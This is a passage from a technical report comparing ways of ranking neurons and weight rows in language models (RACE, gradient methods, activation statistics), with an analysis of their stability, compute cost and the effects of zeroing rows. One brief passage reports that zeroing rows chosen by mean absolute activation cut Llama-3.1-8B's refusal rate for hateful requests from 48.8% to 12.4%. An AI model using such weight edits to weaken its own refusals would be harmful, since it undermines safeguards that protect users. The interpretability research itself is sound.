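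This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts nearly identical lists for long recordings. OLMo's answers are probably not hundreds of times shorter than Qwen3-4B's. The paper doesn't report the number of observations for OLMo or how many neurons the two lists share, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

The lower bound also has a higher index than the mean in all six MLP comparisons, four on Qwen3-4B and two on OLMo. If the lists were almost the same, one would expect each to win some of the comparisons. The six results aren't independent, because they share benchmarks, baselines and often neurons, but the pattern is a reason to suspect that the lists differ more than the printed formulas imply. One possible cause is that the baseline averages only positive contributions.

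Removing the MLP neurons that SNR picked was mostly harmless on Qwen3-4B, but not on OLMo. At 5%, removing SNR's picks from OLMo lowers MMLU-Redux from 84.70 to 46.21, a far larger drop than under any other rule, though it damages maths less than removing the neurons picked by the mean. Despite the filter, SNR seems to pick neurons that OLMo needs for almost everything.

### Attention neurons

The lower bound does less well on attention neurons. The comparison also includes two gradient-based methods, GxAct and AttnLRP. GxAct multiplies each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score of the answer token changes with that activation. AttnLRP works backwards from the same score, dividing it among the units of each layer. The table gives the specificity index for attention neurons in Qwen3-4B.

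| Ranking rule | Code, unfiltered | Code, filtered | Maths, unfiltered | Maths, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GxAct | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| AttnLRP | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute activation | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.28 |
| Empirical mean | 1.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SNR | 1.71 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Lower bound | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

On unfiltered code, AttnLRP and SNR both beat the lower bound. On filtered maths, mean absolute activation has clearly the highest index. Removing the neurons it picks cuts MATH-500 to 73.20 and AMC to 41.60, while removing those picked by the lower bound leaves the scores at 90.60 and 72.39. The lower bound leads only on filtered code, where every index is below 0.3. On OLMo, no rule finds attention neurons specific to maths.

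SNR works well here, so its failure on Qwen3-4B's MLP neurons is not general. Removing the five attention neurons it picks in each layer lowers HumanEval+ to 50.00, close to the lower bound's 45.73. Perhaps few attention neurons have contributions as tiny and steady as D's, but checking this would require the lists.

Wang and colleagues suggest that attention neurons serve many kinds of text, so the filter removes most of the useful ones. They compare the top 1% of neurons ranked by the lower bound on code, maths and Wikipedia text. Of the attention neurons on at least one of these lists, 26.4% are on all three, compared with only 8.5% of the MLP neurons. Their explanation fits the fall from 1.62 to 0.29 on code, but it doesn't explain why mean absolute activation improves from 0.00 to 1.28 on maths with the same filter.

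Llama-3.1-8B is an exception to the weak attention results. Suppressing the 50 filtered attention neurons per layer that the lower bound selects reduces MATH-500 from 50.40 to 27.00 and AMC from 24.63 to 6.72, while MMLU-Redux falls from 72.91 to 67.35. The only comparison for this model is the negative score, so the test can't show whether the lower bound is better than a plain average.

### Gradient-based methods and their cost

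Removing the MLP neurons that gradient-based methods select changes behaviour, but it often harms far more than the target ability. Removing five neurons per layer from GxAct's code list reduces MBPP+ to 10.32 and HumanEval+ to 5.49, but also reduces MATH-500 to 1.80 and MMLU-Redux to 15.25, which is below chance for four options. Removing the neurons on AttnLRP's unfiltered list hardly affects HumanEval+. With the filter and 1% of each layer removed, AttnLRP eliminates coding ability almost completely, with scores of 0.00 on MBPP+ and 3.05 on HumanEval+, but AMC also falls to 35.07.

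The lower bound has the higher specificity index in all four MLP tests on Qwen3-4B. On filtered maths, the lower bound scores 1.76, GxAct 1.46 and the empirical mean 1.36.

Removing the same number of neurons for every method makes this comparison somewhat unfair to any method that finds very influential neurons first. With GxAct, removing one neuron per layer might harm only the target benchmark, while removing five might cause general damage. A fairer test would remove fewer neurons for each method until all methods lowered the target benchmark equally, and then compare the damage elsewhere.

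Qin and colleagues also compare activation and gradient rankings, in three models of about 70 billion parameters. They suppress up to 1,000 units and measure perplexity on Wikipedia text. Suppressing units in order of activation raised perplexity faster than suppressing random units, while the effect of suppressing them in order of gradient soon levelled off. This supports using the simple activation score to find units with a general effect, though it doesn't show whether the score finds units that matter for particular skills.

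The largest advantage of the simple statistics is that they take less compute. The figures given earlier, 0.63 forward runs for the signed contributions and about 144 for each gradient-based method, come from a test with 64 input tokens and 16 generated ones. Wang and colleagues report 130 billion operations for an ordinary forward run, 82 billion for the signed contributions, and about 18,800 billion each for GxAct and AttnLRP.

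The measured compute equals 144 forward runs, but *AttnLRP*, the paper that introduced the method, claims it needs about as much as a single backward pass. A rough calculation suggests how both can be true. Qwen3-4B has about 3.6 billion weights outside its embedding table, and each needs about two operations per token. A forward run therefore takes about 115 billion operations for 16 tokens and 576 billion for all 80, so the reference run of 130 billion apparently covers only the 16 generated tokens. A separate forward and backward run over all 80 tokens for each generated token would take about 18,400 billion operations, close to the measured total. If the reference were a forward run over all 80 tokens, the gradient-based methods would take the compute of about 32 runs instead of 144.

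Even at 32 runs, they take far more compute than averaging contributions. The lower bound, the plain mean and SNR all need about the same compute, because they use the same recorded contributions and differ only in a little arithmetic at the end. Mean absolute activation needs even less, since it doesn't use the output vectors.

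## Does a repeatable ranking find the neurons that matter?

Activation statistics take little compute, so a researcher can easily recalculate them on new inputs and check whether the same neurons rank highest. If they do, the ranking is stable, but it can still miss the neurons that matter if the score measures the wrong thing. For example, a score based only on a model's weights gives the same ranking every time because it uses no data, even if the top neurons don't matter.

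### An audit of seven ranking rules

In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues compared stability with causal importance in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They ranked rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output, and setting the row to zero makes that number zero.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. Two thirds belong to the gate and up matrices of the MLPs, which each hold one row per neuron. Zeroing either of a neuron's two rows sets its activation to zero, because the activation is the product of a gate term and an up term. Each row of the MLP's last matrix computes one coordinate of the MLP's output from all the neurons.

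The seven rules are:

- Random choice, as a control.
- Weight magnitude, the average absolute weight in the row.
- Wanda, Sun and colleagues' weight-times-activation pruning score, added up over the row.
- Mean absolute activation, the average size of the row's output.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in the AttnLRP version, which here starts from the model's prediction error.
- Integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients over 16 steps between an input of zeros and the real input.
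- A consensus rule, which averages each row's ranks under LRP and IG.

The test has four steps:

1. Score the rows on 128 short passages from Wikipedia.
2. Sort all the model's rows in a single list.
3. Set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero and measure perplexity on 256 other passages.
4. Start again from the intact model and do the same with the highest-ranked 30%.

Perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, depends on p, the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

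perplexity = exp( −average of log p )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The intact Llama-3.1-8B scores 10.6. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score 128,256.

If a ranking is right, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm, and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation compares the ranking from 8 passages with the ranking from all 128, and a value of 1 means both put the rows in the same order.

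| Rule | Rank correlation | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |
| Weight magnitude | 1 (uses no data) | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
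| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |

Mean absolute activation ranks rows in nearly the same order from 8 passages as from 128. Yet removing the rows it ranks lowest makes the model predict text worse than if it gave every token the same probability. Removing random rows does even more damage, but removing the rows that LRP or IG ranks lowest does far less, although those rankings are less stable. Ranking by weight magnitude is perfectly stable, but removing its lowest-ranked rows does no less damage than removing random rows.

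The last column, calculated for this report, is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities. Eswar and colleagues subtract the perplexities themselves, which puts LRP far ahead of IG because LRP's higher perplexity is in the millions. But a perplexity far above 128,256 mostly reflects how confidently a ruined model predicts the wrong token, so the logarithms give a fairer comparison.

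A list can also be good even if it changes from sample to sample. With 8 passages instead of 128, LRP's two lists of the lowest 30% of rows have an overlap of only 0.64 (shared rows divided by rows on either list), but zeroing the rows on each list gives similar perplexities of 1,092 and 830. Many rows are probably about equally dispensable, so it hardly matters which of them rank lowest.

The pattern is similar in the other models. Zeroing the 30% of neurons with the lowest mean absolute activation gives perplexities from about 66,000 to 188 million, compared with 135 to 993 for LRP and IG. On Llama-3.2-3B, ranking by mean absolute activation is barely better than random choice, with a perplexity of 89,751 against 101,662.

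Gemma-3-12B is the one exception. Zeroing the lowest 10% of its neurons by mean absolute activation leaves perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing the lowest 10% by IG raises it to 57.1. The audit counts 499 weight matrices in this model, many more than seven per block, the count in the other models, so it probably includes the image encoder. If so, the encoder's rows would be inactive on text, and a ranking by activation would correctly put them last.

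A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B zeroed rows to try to make the model refuse harmful requests. Choosing the rows by mean absolute activation lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%, while choosing them by LRP, IG or the consensus rule raised the refusal rates for hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%.

### How far the result reaches

The 30% test compares models that are all badly damaged. When intact, Llama-3.1-8B averages 67.1% accuracy on eight standard benchmarks. Its accuracy falls to 38.3% without the 30% of neurons that IG ranks lowest, and to 29.2% without LRP's lowest 30%. Removing 30% at random leaves it at 31.6%, and removing the 30% with the lowest mean absolute activation leaves it at 29.9%. LRP's much lower perplexity therefore doesn't mean the model can still do anything useful.

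One reason for the damage is that a neuron's activation becomes zero if either of its two rows is zeroed. Zeroing 30% of rows at random therefore zeroes the activations of about half of all MLP neurons.

Smaller removals are more informative. Zeroing the lowest-ranked 5% of rows raises perplexity from 10.6 to 13.3 under IG and to 4,175 under mean absolute activation. But two sets of random removals at 5% gave 101 and 5,647, so the result depends heavily on whether a removal includes a few critical rows. Qin and colleagues' finding that between 3 and 45 units can wreck a model supports this. A ranking could order most rows sensibly and still fail this test because it puts a few critical ones near the bottom.

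LRP's success also depends mainly on which layers it takes rows from. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as LRP had, but chose them at random within the layer. This gave a perplexity of 459, better than LRP's 830. The same control for IG gave 1,301, much worse than IG's 97.8. The pattern was the same in Qwen3-8B, so by this measure IG finds dispensable rows within layers and LRP apparently doesn't.

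The audit has limited implications for RACE. Wang and colleagues rank neurons within each layer and module, which prevents a rule from selecting too many from one place. The audit has no layer-matched control for mean absolute activation, so that rule may have failed partly because everything was sorted in a single list. The audit also scores the outputs of gate and up rows separately, whereas RACE uses their product as a neuron's activation. In RACE's suppression tests, ranking by mean absolute activation did identify MLP neurons that matter for code.

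### Why a biased score can be so stable

We can split a neuron's score on one sample into three parts:

score = importance + bias + noise

The bias is whatever else the score measures, and it stays the same from sample to sample. Only the noise changes. Suppose that, across neurons, importance has a variance of 1, bias a variance of 9 and noise a variance of 0.06, and that the three are unrelated. Two samples then give scores with a correlation of

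(1 + 9) / (1 + 9 + 0.06) = 0.994

but the correlation between score and importance is only 1/√10.06, or 0.32. A second score, with no bias and a noise variance of 0.095, has a lower correlation between samples, 0.913, and a much higher one with importance, 0.96.

These are invented variances, chosen to match two of the audit's stability figures. In general, if the noise is unrelated to importance, a score that correlates at r between samples can correlate with importance at no more than √r. Stability therefore limits how good a ranking can be, but doesn't guarantee that the ranking tracks importance at all.

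In the audit, differences between matrices probably bias the ranking by mean absolute activation, because some matrices generally produce larger outputs than others, whatever their importance. The published overlaps with random choice imply that this ranking puts about 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's attention rows in its lowest 30%, but only about 26% of its MLP rows. The ranking also has a correlation of −0.44 with IG's and −0.36 with LRP's, so it tends to reverse their order.

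Collecting more data reduces only the noise in the ranking. When Eswar and colleagues increased the number of passages from 8 to 128, the perplexity after removing the 30% of rows with the lowest Wanda scores rose from 196,927 to 360,083.

Small error bars don't show that a neuron matters either, because they measure only the precision of its score. After the earlier rescaling, neuron D has a mean absolute activation of 10 with a standard error of 0.27, so it would rank first in almost every new sample despite its tiny effect. Rescaling doesn't affect RACE's score, but the lower bound can be just as precise for a contribution that later layers erase.

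### How stable RACE's ranking is

Wang and colleagues measured how stable RACE's ranking is by scoring Qwen3-4B's neurons on subsets of the 378 MBPP+ problems. For each subset, they compared the top 1% of neurons in each layer with the top 1% found using all 378 problems. The table gives the overlap, averaged over layers.

| Problems (N) | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
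| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With about 97 MLP neurons in each list, an overlap of 0.58 means two lists share about 71 neurons, 0.82 means 88, and 0.92 means 93. Ten problems are therefore enough to find nearly three quarters of the final list.

However, every subset is part of the full set, which inflates the overlap. If σ² is the variance of a neuron's average contribution from one problem to another, the difference between its mean on N of the problems and its mean on all 378 has a variance of

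σ² × (1/N − 1/378)

If the N problems were new, the minus sign would be a plus. This has almost no effect for N = 10. For N = 300, it would make the typical difference between the two means 2.9 times larger, so the 0.92 is much too optimistic as a forecast for new data.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how similar the lists from two separate sets of 378 problems would be. The variance of the difference between their means would be 2σ²/378, the same as for N = 126. Interpolating in the table gives an overlap of about 0.84 for MLP neurons. This estimate assumes that the problems are independent and equally long, and that the overlap depends only on how far the means differ. It also relies on a single random order of the problems, because the paper uses one seed.

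Wang and colleagues didn't run this test on any of their baselines, so we can't tell from the table whether RACE is more stable than a plain mean. With 100 or more problems, the lower bound is so close to the mean that ranking by either would probably give similar overlaps. A ranking by weight magnitude would score 1.00 in every row. RACE's attention list is more stable than its MLP list, but the effects of suppressing attention neurons were generally less specific than those of suppressing MLP neurons.

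### When different methods agree

In 2023, Fan and colleagues adopted the working hypothesis that neurons picked by several methods are the ones that matter, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare a ranking with. They compared each method with a consensus list and also calculated its average overlap with the other five methods. Probeless again came first, with an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random choice.

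According to their abstract, ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but the introduction limits this claim to the best-performing methods. An average overlap of 0.27 means the lists share about 42% of their neurons. Three of the six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in how they penalise large weights, so their votes are not independent.

Earlier researchers had mostly judged a ranking by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as tense from the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov showed in 2021 that this doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. They tested the probes from two methods on seven rankings: three methods' lists, the same lists reversed, and a random one.

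In about half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. One of the probes partly memorised which words went with which label, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the neurons.

Voting does not need a probe, but rules that share a bias can determine the result. In the July 2026 audit, the rank correlations between weight magnitude, Wanda and mean absolute activation on Llama-3.1-8B are between 0.71 and 0.88, while the correlation between LRP and IG is only 0.65. If we score each of these five rules by its average correlation with the other four, mean absolute activation comes first with 0.20 and IG comes last with −0.18, even though IG did best of the five in the removal test.

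Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Eswar and colleagues also zeroed only the rows that both LRP and IG ranked in their lowest 30%, about a fifth of the model. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose from 18.6 to 20.9, compared with 76.5 when they zeroed IG's lowest 20%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 10.6 to 10.7, but this figure needs checking because zeroing just the consensus rule's lowest 5% of rows, which should all belong to this group, gave 12.6.

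Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the refusal experiment, LRP and IG shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows, but both lists worked. If a model has several sets of rows that can produce the same behaviour, two good methods may find different sets.

The bootstrap, which resamples prompts as described earlier, checks agreement between datasets instead of methods. It works for both rankings and explanations, such as the claim that a neuron responds to plural nouns. That explanation is stable if it remains the best one in 950 of 1,000 resamples. If verbs are the best explanation in 400 of them, a researcher should report both.

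Comparing resamples with one another also avoids the inflation in RACE's table, because two resamples differ about as much as two new sets of problems would. But a bootstrap can't detect a bias present in every resample, such as the one that favours the rescaled neuron D.

### Does zeroing distort the test?

Removing units can push a model into unfamiliar states, and the damage may come from that rather than from losing anything important. Some researchers therefore retrain the model after each removal. But retraining also lets the rest of the model take over the removed units' work, so the test measures whether those units are replaceable.

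Eswar and colleagues reply that they zero the same number of rows at both ends of the ranking, so any general shock should cancel when they take the difference between the two results. Choosing rows at random supports this, since the difference in loss is then close to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. They also point out that the edited models in the refusal experiment had to keep their general abilities, and that zeroing random rows in the same layers did not produce the same refusals.

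The disturbance from zeroing rows cancels only if it is equally large at both ends of the ranking. For mean absolute activation it isn't, because zeroing a very active row changes the model's internal numbers more than zeroing a nearly inactive one. The difference of 1.9 for this ranking could therefore partly reflect the size of the disturbance.

Shock is a less convincing explanation for the damage caused by zeroing the rows with the lowest mean absolute activation. Their outputs are already close to zero, so zeroing them changes those outputs very little. Yet zeroing even 5% of them raises perplexity to 4,175, while zeroing the same number of rows chosen by IG raises it only to 13.3. The choice of rows must therefore account for most of the difference.

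Replacing each row's output with its average would keep the model closer to its usual states, but it would make a large constant output look unimportant, as with neuron A. Running the audit both ways would separate the rows whose variation matters from those whose constant output matters.
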